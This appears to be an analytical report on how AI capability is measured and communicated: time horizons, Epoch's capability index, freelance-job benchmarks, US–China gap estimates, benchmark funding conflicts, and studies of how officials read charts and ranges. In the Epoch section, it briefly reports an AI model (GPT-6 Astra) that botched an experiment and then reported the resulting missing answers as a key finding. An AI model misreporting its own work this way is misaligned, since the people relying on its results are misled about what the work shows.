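In a September post, also called *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI explained how it judges success. An AI agent classified the outcomes, and OpenAI excluded tasks with uncertain outcomes. The post doesn't give the share of tasks excluded, but excluding them could make the reported success rate misleading. For example, if 30 of every 100 tasks had uncertain outcomes and agents completed 32 of the other 70, the reported rate would be 46%, while the true rate could be between 32% and 62%.

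A task that an agent doesn't finish alone may still be completed with human help. In the six months before the September post, over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention. The web summary of Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, describes agents' 25% score on complex coding tasks as a 75% failure rate. Agents probably completed some of that 75% with a researcher's help.

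### Epoch's work and freelance jobs

Epoch tested models on its own staff's work, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. Graders checked the results by hand against the requirements an employee would have to meet, and the score was the share met (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). In October, the two best models averaged 65%.

But a score of 65% still means a failed task, because Epoch would have rejected or revised every result. For instance, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment that allowed other models too few tokens, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported the missing answers as a key finding about those models. An employee who submitted this would have to redo the work, even if the rest was good.

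By November, Hong had tested newer models for *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026). Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 17 points more than GPT-6.2 Astra's 65%, though the two were nearly level on Epoch's capability index. None of the six models met the employee standard on any task. The results would support either the headline "AI still can't do any of our jobs" or "the best model now meets about four-fifths of our requirements".

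Epoch's selection of tasks also makes the first headline more likely. It dropped a basic chart-making task from the test because Claude Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If Epoch keeps removing the tasks models can do, models will keep failing all the tasks that remain. The test is useful for finding where models go wrong, but the number of tasks they pass can't show how much of Epoch's work AI has taken over.

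The *Remote Labor Index* is a better guide to change over time, because it includes both jobs that models can do and jobs they can't. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) gave AI agents 240 real freelance projects in 23 fields and counted how often the result was at least as good as a professional's. The best agent succeeded on six projects, or 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported about 21% for GPT-6 Astra and 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, which would be about 99 of the 240 projects.

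This is probably the clearest evidence that progress extends beyond tidy benchmarks, though the new scores come from a company that sells one of the models. A project that is nearly good enough counts as a failure on the index, so a modest improvement in the agents can make many more projects pass at once. The rise from 2.5% to 41.3% therefore doesn't mean that the agents became 16 times as capable. Still, a client who could hand over almost none of these jobs in 2025 could now hand over a large minority of them, if the client could tell which jobs the agents would do well enough.

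### Naam's comparison

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam (2026) criticized forecasts based on METR's chart by comparing the time horizons they imply with company data on horizons for real work inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the implied horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's.

The long horizons in this comparison are inferred from Epoch's capability index, not measured by METR. This inference assumes that the relationship between index scores and horizons in older models also holds for newer ones. Because horizons grow exponentially, a small error in that relationship can cause an error of many hours in the estimated horizon.

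Naam's essay also gives a ratio of 133 for OpenAI, based on an inferred horizon of 26.7 hours for the most advanced models in September. Dividing that horizon by the ratio gives about 12 minutes for OpenAI's real tasks, and the matching ratio of 177 for Google gives about 9 minutes. If the same company figures were used for the ratios of 33 and 41, the inferred horizons for those ratios are between six and seven hours.

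Those values look reasonable. The November update by Kinniment and colleagues estimated that the leading models could complete tasks about a working week long, presumably at 50% success. If task length falls by the same ratio as GPT-5's between 50% and 80% success, 40 hours would become about seven. So the conversion probably doesn't produce the 33-fold gap, although it may inflate the 133-fold one.

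Most of the gap more likely comes from differences in the tasks. A researcher at OpenAI may give an agent two sentences of instructions and assume it knows the rest, while METR's instructions are complete. Someone who knows the project would also do the same work faster than METR's newcomers. An agent that needs even one hint from a researcher has not completed the task alone.

The success rate matters too. OpenAI's published figures allow a rough check. Suppose the tasks in the two-to-four-hour group take 2.8 hours and those in the four-to-eight-hour group take 5.7. Drawing a curve like METR's through the two success rates gives these horizons:

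| Success rate | March 2026 | October 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 2.6-fold |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3-fold |

Each curve is based on only two points and extends far below the shortest tasks used, so the bottom row is especially uncertain, though it is close to Naam's 12 minutes. The 50% horizon doubled about every five months, not much slower than METR's recent trend, while the 80% horizon hardly grew. Naam also argues that horizons for real work are growing far more slowly than in the forecasts. These figures support that claim at 80% but much less so at 50%.

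Models fail some real work tasks for reasons unrelated to length, such as a request that is impossible or leaves out something essential. If 15% of tasks can't be done as stated, a model has to succeed at 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. Better models will handle longer tasks but still fail the impossible ones, so the 80% horizon stays short.

Naam's title goes too far, because the company data don't show that METR measured its own tasks wrongly. But Naam's warning about how people use the chart is right. An official who reads a seven-hour horizon at 80% success as the length of job a company can safely hand over to AI will overestimate that length many times over.

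### How both results can be right

The results of the 2025 trial conflict less with METR's chart than they seem to. The developers in METR's trial worked on tasks that took an hour or two, while the leading models' 50% horizon was only about 40 minutes in January 2025. For at least part of the trial, the chart therefore implied that AI would fail at most of those tasks.

A failed attempt costs time, and so does a successful one. Take a task that needs 60 minutes by hand. The developer spends 25 minutes instructing the AI and checking the result, and does the whole task by hand if the AI has failed:

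average time = 25 + (1 − chance of success) × 60

If AI has a 40% chance of success, the task takes 61 minutes on average, slightly longer than without AI. At 50% it takes 55 minutes, and at 80% it takes 37. So a model can improve a lot before it saves anyone time, and after that the savings grow quickly. Developers who know their code well can do the task faster by hand, so for them AI has to succeed more often to be worth using.

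When AI speeds up one part of a job, the percentage of time saved is also smaller for the job as a whole. If programming takes up 40% of someone's week and AI makes it three times as fast, the week's work takes 27% less time. Even if AI did the programming instantly, the saving would be only 40%. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up a growing share of its researchers' effort.

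Data from ordinary companies suggest that some of the work moves to someone else. *Vibe Coding* cites figures from Faros AI, which tracks 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams. By May 2026, individual developers were still producing more with AI, but the time spent reviewing their code and the number of bugs per developer had grown several times faster than their output.

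## Benchmark indexes and gaps counted in months

Testing models on real jobs is slow and expensive, so officials who want to compare many models, or two countries, mostly have to use benchmarks. Because any one benchmark is a poor guide, Epoch and the US government combine many into a single score for each model, then convert the difference between two scores into a length of time. A statement like "Chinese models are seven months behind" is easy to understand and repeat, but estimates of that gap published within a few months of each other in 2026 ranged from a couple of weeks to eight months.

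### Why a single benchmark isn't enough

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests AI models for the US government and belongs to the standards agency NIST. In April 2026 it evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, the strongest Chinese model it had tested up to then. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* includes these results:

| Benchmark | DeepSeek V4 Pro | OpenAI's GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
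| Competition mathematics (OTIS-AIME 2025) | 97% | 100% |
| Fixing bugs in public code (SWE-Bench Verified) | 74% | 81% |
| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench) | 44% | 78% |
| Hacking challenges (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 32% | 71% |

The models look about equal on the mathematics test, which is saturated, but one looks twice as good as the other on the hacking test.

Benchmarks can also leak. If the questions and answers are online, they may end up in a model's training data, or a developer may train on very similar problems. CAISI built PortBench itself and hasn't published it, so the much wider gap there may be partly because DeepSeek had prepared for the public test. It may also be because PortBench is better at separating strong models from weaker ones. OpenAI's small model, GPT-5.4 mini, scored 73% on the public coding test and 41% on PortBench, almost the same drop as DeepSeek's.

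Percentage points measure different things on different benchmarks, and even within the same benchmark. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* explains that a test may contain many tasks of about the same difficulty. A model that reaches that level gains many points at once and few afterward, even if it keeps improving at the same pace.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch launched its index, the ECI, in October 2025. The method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which Google DeepMind commissioned and wrote jointly with Epoch. The method adapts item response theory, which examiners use to compare students who took different exams. Epoch estimates the difficulty of benchmarks and the strength of models together, using models tested on several benchmarks to tell which benchmarks are harder, and results on the harder ones to tell which models are stronger.

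Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula for the score a model should get on a benchmark:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α × (C − D)))

C is the model's capability, or ECI score. D is the benchmark's difficulty on the same scale, and α is the benchmark's slope, or how sharply scores rise as models improve. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%.

Epoch's example uses two benchmarks, WeirdML and ARC-AGI, which both have a difficulty of 145.4 but have different slopes.

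| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Model A, capability 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Model B, capability 150 | 59% | 72% |

The models are ten ECI points apart, and their scores differ by 20 percentage points on WeirdML and 47 on ARC-AGI. Averaging the raw percentages would hide this difference between the benchmarks.

The formula also works in reverse. Suppose Model A has taken only WeirdML and scored 39%, while Model B has taken only ARC-AGI and scored 72%. They have no test in common, but each score implies a capability:

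Model A: 145.4 + ln(0.39 ÷ 0.61) ÷ 0.08 ≈ 139.8
Model B: 145.4 + ln(0.72 ÷ 0.28) ÷ 0.21 ≈ 149.9

One score isn't enough to rate a model, so Epoch requires at least four between 10% and 90%. The range matters because a model that scores 99% could be slightly or vastly better than the test requires. The index doesn't use release dates or training compute, so any trend over time comes from the benchmark scores.

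The scale is arbitrary. Capability and difficulty enter the formula only as the difference C − D, so adding 100 to every capability and every difficulty would leave the predictions unchanged, as would doubling them all and halving the slopes. Epoch therefore sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, which fixes the scale for all other scores.

Scores also change when Epoch adds data or revises its method. In Epoch AI's data through December 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro leads GPT-5.2 by two points. In its May 2026 data, GPT-5.2 leads by 0.3 points, although neither model had changed. Small differences near the top of the ranking are therefore weak evidence that one model is better than another.

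### From scores to months

To express a gap in months, an analyst looks up when the leader passed the follower's current best score. The example below uses a few models from Epoch's May 2026 data to compare open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with closed ones, which are available only through the developer's service. The two Kimi models come from the Chinese company Moonshot.

| | January 27, 2026 | April 23, 2026 |
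|---|---|---|
| Best open-weight model | Kimi K2.5, 148.2 | Kimi K2.6, 151.6 |
| Best closed model | GPT-5.2 Pro, 154.2 | GPT-5.5 Pro, 159.4 |
| Difference in score | 6.0 points | 7.8 points |
| When closed models passed the open model's score | August 7, 2025 (GPT-5) | November 18, 2025 (Gemini 3 Pro) |
| Gap in time | 5.7 months | 5.1 months |

Between January and April, the open-weight models fell further behind in points but came slightly closer in months. This happens when the leader speeds up. If the leader gains one point a month, a follower six months behind is six points behind. If the leader then gains two points a month, a follower only four months behind is eight points behind. Politicians can therefore cite the same dataset to say that the gap is closing or that it is widening.

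The number of months depends on how the analyst counts. Companies release models in steps, so the leader almost never had a model with exactly the follower's score. In the April example, Kimi K2.6 falls between GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Counting from Gemini 3 Pro, the nearest model above it, gives 5.1 months, while counting from GPT-5, the nearest below, gives 8.5. Drawing a straight line between the two gives 6.9. The pseudonymous scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, notes that the first two methods err in opposite directions and prefers to fit a smooth trend line to each group, which seems sensible when there are enough models.

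### The gaps Epoch reports

Every model that led the index between 2023 and the end of 2025 was American. Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed by an average of 7 months over that period, with the gap ranging from 4 to 14 months. It reached 14 months just before a Chinese model surpassed GPT-4 in May 2024. At the end of 2025, no Chinese model had passed OpenAI's o3, released that April. According to the May 2026 scores, Kimi K2.5 passed o3 in January 2026.

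Open-weight models lagged by an average of four months from January to May 2026, slightly more than the three-month average Epoch AI found for 2023 to October 2025. This comparison overlaps heavily with the one between Chinese and American models, because nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight and the leading American ones are closed.

The four-month figure depends on a generous rule. Epoch refits the index many times on random resamples of the scores, and counts an open model as having caught up if it beats the closed model in at least 5% of the refits. If the open model's central estimate has to be higher than the closed model's, the lag is six months. Epoch also gives the average score gap, 8 points, and compares it to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which came out eight and a half months apart. A reader could reasonably take 4, 6 or 8.5 months from the same article.

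Epoch thinks its estimate may be too low. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones, plausibly because their developers put more effort into raising public scores. Leading American companies also don't release some of their best models, and the index can include only models with enough public results.

Other organizations report the gap as a percentage. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) concluded that the gap between the top American and Chinese models had "closed almost completely," and Caixin Global (2026) reported Stanford's figure as 2.7%. In July, *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) cited Bloomberg Intelligence's finding that the gap had fallen from 9% to 6% in a month. By October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at around 3%.

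A model can score only a few percent below another and still be many months behind. In CAISI's DeepSeek evaluation, the Chinese model averaged only two points less than GPT-5.5 on the three mathematics tests, but CAISI still judged it eight months behind overall. Percentage gaps on an index are misleading because they depend on the values chosen for its reference models. Kimi K2.6 scores 5% below GPT-5.5 Pro on Epoch's index, but the gap would be 13% if Epoch had fixed its two reference models at 30 and 50 instead of 130 and 150.

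### The US government's evaluations

President Trump's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to evaluate leading Chinese models and publish the results, according to NIST. CAISI uses its own method, which closely resembles the one behind Epoch's index. It treats each task as a separate exam question, while Epoch treats a whole benchmark as one question, and it gives all tasks the same slope. CAISI reports scores on a scale where each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten.

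DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. A difference of 460 points multiplies the odds of success by 10^1.15, or about 14. On a task where V4 has an even chance, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time. CAISI found V4 similar to GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier.

DeepSeek's own results suggested a lag of about two months. CAISI tested V4 on benchmarks that DeepSeek hadn't reported, including two that aren't public, and the model did worse on several of them. NIST states that CAISI chose its tests in advance and reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to rule out a faulty setup. Both steps make CAISI's larger estimate more believable.

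CAISI has an interest in the results. NIST describes it as a key part of the agency's efforts to "secure and advance American leadership in AI." DeepSeek has the opposite interest, and it chose which benchmarks to report.

CAISI's estimate of an eight-month lag and Epoch's of four months, for roughly the same period, conflict less than they seem to. Matching V4 to GPT-5 means counting from a model that V4 has already equaled, which gives a longer lag than counting from the model that surpassed it. In the Kimi K2.6 example, that choice alone accounts for more than three months. Epoch's rule about near-ties accounts for another two months in its average. CAISI's use of private tests probably explains some of the remaining difference, since Epoch expects open models to do worse on them. But CAISI also fitted trend lines to American and Chinese models, and these were also about eight months apart,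 so the method of counting can't explain the whole difference.

By June the gap looked smaller. NIST's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that this Chinese model, released on June 16, was about as capable as GPT-5.2, which came out six months earlier. In cybersecurity it matched Claude Opus 4.6, which was about four months older. Z.ai claimed more, placing the model's coding ability between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8.

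On a benchmark that measures how far a model gets in building a working attack on a browser component, GLM-5.2 earned 21% of the available credit and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview earned 57%. An official who has to protect a network would learn much more from those scores than from being told of a four-month lag in cybersecurity, which sounds minor.

### The Kimi K3 dispute

Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, beat the newest American models in front-end coding tests run by the evaluator Arena. It also ranked above Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until the month before, in Arena's broader text ranking. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that American policymakers had until then taken comfort in estimates that the US led by six to twelve months. The Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* reports that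 Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute wrote that the model had overturned the conventional wisdom. The chamber's headline put the remaining gap at a couple of weeks.

A week after Kimi K3's release, however, NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported that US and British testers had found the model well behind leading American models at exploiting software flaws. The Decoder noted that this fitted UK AISI's earlier estimate of a four-to-seven-month lag for open models, down from six to ten months at the start of 2025.

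Both accounts could be right, because designing a web page and breaking into a browser are different skills. The government's evidence was also thin. CAISI based Kimi K3's overall cyber score on a single benchmark of 41 tasks, and NIST warned that this made the score's confidence interval wider than those of other models.

If Moonshot trained Kimi K3 partly on the outputs of American models, as a White House science adviser alleged, the lag would measure how long copying takes and would be little evidence of how fast Moonshot could advance without a leader to copy. An official deciding whether to restrict access to American models needs to know whether the lag reflects copying or independent progress.

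The estimates kept changing in the autumn. In October, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reported that Moonshot's next model had passed GPT-6 Astra on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. A month later, *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) warned that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind because of export controls and a crackdown on copying from American models. Epoch's seven-month average includes none of these models, so anyone who quotes it now should give the years it covers.

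### Lewis's objection to equal units

A gap in months uses the index only to decide which of two models is better. Claims about the pace of progress also require a point to represent the same amount of progress anywhere on the scale. Otherwise, an increase from 8 points a year to 15 wouldn't necessarily mean that progress sped up. Epoch AI's *FAQ* says that, in theory, a rise from 100 to 110 should be as "impressive" as a rise from 140 to 150, and a steeper line should mean faster progress.

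Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that nobody has shown that the ECI, or any other measure of AI capability, has equal units. Temperature has equal units, since heating a cup of water from 10 to 20 degrees takes as much heat as heating it from 20 to 30. Test scores usually don't. If one student gets 6 out of 10 on a mathematics test and another gets 4, the first is probably better at mathematics, but it would be silly to conclude that they are 50% better.

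The ECI's units come from the S-shaped curve in its formula. On a benchmark of slope one, going from 27% to 50% counts as one unit of capability, and going from 27% to 88% counts as three. Epoch chose this curve because it is the usual one, but a cruder curve made of straight lines fits the data about equally well. Lewis concedes that using a different curve wouldn't change the overall picture much.

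The more serious worry is that researchers design benchmarks around the models of the day. Epoch's index shows progress speeding up around April 2024, about when reasoning models were arriving. But researchers were also publishing many new tests of mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning then, which are the tasks those models do best. Changing the mix of tests can by itself make progress appear to speed up.

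Suppose models steadily gain 10 points a year at reasoning and 2 at everything else. If reasoning makes up 20% of a simple average, the average rises by 3.6 points a year. If new tests raise that share to 70%, it rises by 7.6. The chart would show progress doubling even though the models were improving at the same rates as before. The ECI is more sophisticated than an average, but it still summarizes whatever tests people include.

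Lewis found some evidence for this in benchmarks released since 2024, which separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as older ones do. METR's time horizons also show acceleration, but growth speeds up at about the point where models move from the suite's very short tasks to its longer ones, which probably separate models more sharply. If so, the two charts share a flaw and don't support each other. WeirdML, a single benchmark, showed no acceleration.

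Lewis fairly calls this evidence "far from conclusive," because the same pattern would appear if progress really had accelerated and the new benchmarks happened to be sharper. The cleanest check would be a varied set of tests that stays unchanged over the whole period, since one benchmark is too few.

Time horizons have units that everybody understands, but Lewis doubts that they measure capability in equal steps either. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was more than twice its estimate for Opus 4.5. If each minute of horizon were an equal amount of capability, that single upgrade would have been a bigger advance than all previous AI progress combined, which almost nobody believes. Epoch AI noted that when the index came out, five ECI points corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's horizon, so models that form a nearly straight line on an ECI chart form an exponential curve on a chart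 of time horizons.

### What survives without equal units

Many practical questions don't need equal units. If every ECI score were squared, or the top half of the scale were stretched to twice its length, the models would stay in the same order, and Gemini 3 Pro would still have passed Kimi K2.6's score on November 18, 2025. The lag would still be 5.1 months, because months are equal units even if ECI points aren't. But a different scale could shrink the reported growth in the point difference from 6.0 to 7.8, so the gap in months is the more reliable result when the two disagree.

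Forecasts can also be useful if they predict something people can check. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* uses its scale to forecast future capabilities. If Epoch uses the index to predict that a model will score 80% on a test it hasn't taken, people can compare the prediction with the actual score, whatever the scale looks like.

This reply is strong, but it doesn't answer every objection. A different mix of tests can change the order of the models and therefore the lag, as the arguments over Kimi K3 showed. Some influential uses also depend on equal units. According to Epoch AI, the AI Futures Project used the ECI to estimate the recent rate of software progress for its forecasts. METR's finding that Anthropic's scores were rising 1.9 times as fast as before also depends on equal units, because it compares slopes. The finding may well be right, but a steeper line on an index isn't enough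 to establish it.

Lewis recommends asking narrower questions where possible. Someone worried about AI and hacking can look at incidents, insurance premiums and tests of hacking ability. For the broad question of how much AI is changing the world, Lewis thinks economic data are the least bad summary, because people care about unemployment directly and understand what a doubling would mean without an explanation. But economic data arrive late, and officials often have to act earlier.

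### FrontierMath and who pays for the tests

An index also depends on its benchmarks being independent of the companies whose models they test. The ECI includes FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems that Epoch built with funding from OpenAI. Epoch did not name OpenAI as the funder when it presented the benchmark in November 2024. It disclosed the funding that December, when OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about a quarter of the problems, far more than any earlier model. OpenAI had access to most of the problems and their solutions. It had agreed not to train on them, but outsiders could not check whether it had complied.

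The late disclosure damaged trust in FrontierMath because readers had thought the test was independent, and some of the mathematicians who wrote its problems hadn't known that OpenAI was funding it. None of this shows that o3's score was inflated, but an official who cited the score in December would have had to explain in January why OpenAI had paid for a benchmark used to test its own model.

Epoch AI kept working with OpenAI but became more open about it, and now publishes details of its funders, clients and conflicts of interest. It also states that OpenAI commissioned FrontierMath Tier 4, the harder set of problems that followed. According to Epoch, that set has 50 problems, including two that are public and 20 in a private holdout set. If a model does much better on the other problems than on the holdout, that suggests it had help with them.

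The holdout set would reveal a large advantage from having seen the problems, but could easily fail to reveal a moderate one. Suppose a model solves 60% of the problems its developer has seen and 8 of the 20 held back, or 40%. The 95% confidence interval for the held-back score is about 19% to 61%, which includes 60%, so chance could explain the whole difference.

Google DeepMind and xAI have both commissioned Epoch to evaluate their models' mathematical ability, so Epoch ranks companies that are also its customers. Disclosing this doesn't remove the conflict of interest. An official can compare Epoch's rankings with those of CAISI, which doesn't depend on those companies for income.

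## How non-specialists read such figures

Officials can misread an accurate figure even when it comes from an independent source. Psychologists and economists have tested how people read growth curves, ranges and study results, and a few of these experiments included officials. A limited search found no experiment that showed METR's or Epoch's charts to policymakers or tested how the public reads AI forecasts or benchmark scores. The experiments below used epidemics, unemployment figures and aid programs, so applying their results to AI charts is an inference.

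### Underestimating exponential growth

People tend to underestimate exponential growth because they imagine that it adds roughly the same amount each time. Psychologists call this exponential growth bias. *Exponential Growth Bias of Infectious Diseases* traces research on it to the 1970s and notes that even people with advanced training in mathematics show it.

Schonger and Sele (2020), in *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*, tested whether different wording reduces the tendency to underestimate exponential growth. In March 2020, while Switzerland's schools and most of its shops were closed, they gave 459 university students outside science and engineering a problem about an invented epidemic. A country has 974 cases, and the number grows by 26% a day, which is the same as doubling every three days, and reaches about a million after 30 days. Each student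 saw one version of the problem and answered without a calculator.

| What students read | What they had to estimate | Median answer | Share who underestimated the growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grows 26% a day | Cases after 30 days | 15,000 | 90% |
| Doubles every 3 days | Cases after 30 days | 256,000 | 67% |
| Grows 26% a day | Time to reach a million | 30 days | 42% |
| Doubles every 3 days | Time to reach a million | 30 days | 21% |

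The 79% in the last row includes students who expected a million cases too early, since they also count as unbiased, so fewer than 79% may have been right. The arithmetic was also easy, because thirty days is exactly ten doublings, and some students could work out in their heads that ten doublings multiply a number by about a thousand. Even so, the wording made a very large difference. If the result carries over to AI, officials will understand a doubling time better than a monthly growth rate, and they will find "when will AI manage a month's work?" easier to answer than "how long a task will AI manage in two years?" METR already tends to present its trend in both of the easier ways.

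In *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, Lammers, Crusius and Gast (2020) told Americans how many COVID-19 cases the country had and that the number was doubling every three days, then asked them to forecast the number 15 days later. Some participants had to write down an estimate for every third day up to then. Their final forecasts were 173% higher than those of participants who estimated only the final number, and they supported social distancing more. A briefing on AI could help its readers in the same way by printing the intermediate values.

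### Linear and logarithmic graphs

In *The scale of COVID‐19 graphs affects understanding, attitudes, and policy preferences*, Romano, Sotis and colleagues (2020) showed about 2,000 US residents a graph of American COVID-19 deaths. Half saw it with a linear axis and half with a logarithmic one. The researchers asked which of two roughly week-long periods had the larger rise in deaths. They reported in *The public doesn't understand logarithmic graphs often used to portray COVID-19* (2020) that 84% of the linear group answered correctly, compared with 41% of the logarithmic group. Guessing would have given about 50%, so the logarithmic graph misled many people. For an invented disease, the study's regression implies a larger gap, 92% against 10%. Both groups were about equally confident in their answers.

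Participants also predicted what the death toll would be a week later. The actual total was 54,256, while the linear group's forecasts averaged 63,429 and the logarithmic group's averaged 71,250. Both averages were too high, probably because the epidemic was slowing. Romano and colleagues suggest that the large numbers at the top of the logarithmic axis raised estimates.

The study is weak evidence that a chart's scale changes what the public wants, though people who argue this often find it useful. When the researchers simply compared the two groups, no difference in worry or policy views was statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Significant differences appeared only after they adjusted for other variables, including how well people had understood the graph. Since the scale itself affects understanding, adjusting for understanding can distort the comparison. *Logarithmic versus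 Linear Visualizations of COVID-19 Cases Do Not Affect Citizens’ Support* (Sevi, Aviña and colleagues, 2020) found no effect of the scale on Canadians' support for confinement.

Romano and colleagues recommended linear graphs for the general public, or at least showing both scales. Melnik-Leroy, Aidokas and colleagues (2023) showed in *Is my visualization better than yours?* that whether this advice holds depends on what readers need from the graph. They gave 95 students in Vilnius a graph of invented outbreaks in Spain, Finland and the Czech Republic.

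| Question | Correct with a linear axis | Correct with a logarithmic axis |
|---|---|---|
| How many new cases did Spain have on day 6? | 86% | 42% |
| In which period did Spain's daily cases rise more? | 95% | 42% |
| Will Czech cases grow like Spain's or like Finland's? | 60% | 96% |

The early Czech outbreak looked flat on the linear graph, much like Finland's small one, but the logarithmic graph showed that it was climbing as Spain's had. Computer science students did no better than language students at first, but they gained more from a short lesson on the two scales.

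A logarithmic axis probably helps people forecast exponential growth because it shows that growth as a straight line, which is easy to continue. Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022), in *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs*, tested 521 people and found that they extended straight trends precisely and with little bias. Hutzler, Richlan and colleagues (2021), in *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth*, explained logarithmic scales to 122 volunteers, then asked them to forecast the next ten days of invented epidemics. With a logarithmic axis, forecasts were close to correct when growth averaged 31% a day but too low when it was faster. Underestimates were larger with linear axes, and largest when the axis extended far above the data to leave room for a bigger outbreak.

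METR's usual logarithmic chart is probably the better choice for an official who wants to know whether progress has sped up, but it shows poorly how much longer the tasks have become. A line of explanation above the chart may not be enough, since Romano's team had also explained the scale to its participants.

### Does a range lower trust?

None of the five official documents that cited METR's horizons gave a numerical range for them. People who write for the public often fear that admitting uncertainty will make readers distrust a number. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues tested whether it does in four online experiments with 4,249 people and one on the BBC News website with 1,531 readers (*The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, 2020).

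In the first experiment, some people read, for example, that the UK had an estimated 1,484,000 unemployed people. Others also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, and others were told, without a range, that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower." Across the topics tested, trust in the number averaged 4.52 out of 7 with no mention of uncertainty, 4.31 with a range and 3.51 with the vague statement. The next table combines the four online experiments and gives the effects in standard deviations, a measure of how much people's answers normally vary.

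| How the text expressed uncertainty | Effect on trust in the number | Effect on trust in the source |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical range | −0.15 | −0.03 |
| Vague statement | −0.55 | −0.21 |

Giving a range has a small effect on trust in a number, and among the BBC readers the effect was too small to detect. METR's intervals are much wider than the one for the number of unemployed, but another of the experiments used a range of similar relative width. Participants read that unemployment had fallen by 116,000, with a range from 17,000 to 215,000. The top of that range is nearly 13 times the bottom, compared with 11 times for METR's interval around Claude Opus 4.5. People who saw the estimate followed by this range did not trust the number significantly less, but those who saw the range written as "±99,000" did.

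Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, broadly confirmed these results with 10,519 people in 12 countries. Their further study of 2,309 people in the UK included a forecast of 591 COVID-19 deaths a day. Adding a range of 371 to 1,081 did not significantly lower trust in the forecast, which is encouraging for anyone publishing an extrapolation.

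However, readers may keep trusting the number because they barely take in the range. The British participants did not rate figures with a range as any more uncertain than figures without one. When van der Bles and colleagues halved or doubled the width of a range, people's ratings of the number's uncertainty did not change significantly. The word "estimated" alone had no noticeable effect either. An organization can therefore publish a range with little loss of credibility, but it shouldn't expect the range alone to make readers cautious.

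These experiments tested sentences rather than charts. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, a review of earlier research, describes small focus groups in which a confidence interval on a line graph confused less-educated women and reduced their trust. The evidence therefore supports writing a range next to the estimate more than it supports relying on error bars.

### Officials as subjects

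Officials see more statistics than most people do, but they make some of the same mistakes. Vivalt and Coville (2023), in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, tested 400 people recruited mainly through the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank. About a fifth were policymakers, and the rest were aid agency staff and researchers.

Each person estimated how much an aid program, such as cash payments to families, would raise school enrollment, and gave probabilities for a range of possible results. They then saw invented findings that were better or worse than they had expected, and gave new probabilities. The findings came with a narrow confidence interval, a wide one or none.

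Policymakers were initially more optimistic and more certain than researchers, although they knew less about the programs. All the groups gave more weight to good news than to bad. On one measure, people moved about 17 percentage points further toward a good result than toward a bad one. The difference fell to between 5 and 8 points, and was no longer statistically significant, when the analysis included only people whose updated belief fell between their original belief and the new evidence.

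The effect of this bias on someone reading an AI chart is hard to predict, because fast progress is good news to an official who hopes for economic growth and bad news to one who worries about cyberattacks.

Respondents also seemed to pay too little attention to the width of the confidence intervals, though this result was significant in only one of three versions of the analysis. Vivalt and Coville calculated that after reading six studies, a typical respondent would have a 95% range 2.2 percentage points wide, when the evidence justified 3.2. The intervals still had some effect on how people divided real money between programs, as those who saw wide intervals gave cash payments a share 8.4 percentage points smaller.

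Sample sizes may be easier to understand than confidence intervals. In a follow-up, 877 online workers, none recruited as officials, bid for access to study results. When they saw sample sizes instead of the equivalent confidence intervals, they offered 15% more for the most precise result and 16% less for the least precise one. Both changes brought their bids closer to what the information was worth. Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2019) found in *How Research Affects Policy* that Brazilian mayors and other municipal officials also valued studies with larger samples more highly. An official might therefore learn less from seeing a wide interval than from hearing that METR's first suite had only 14 tasks of eight hours or longer.

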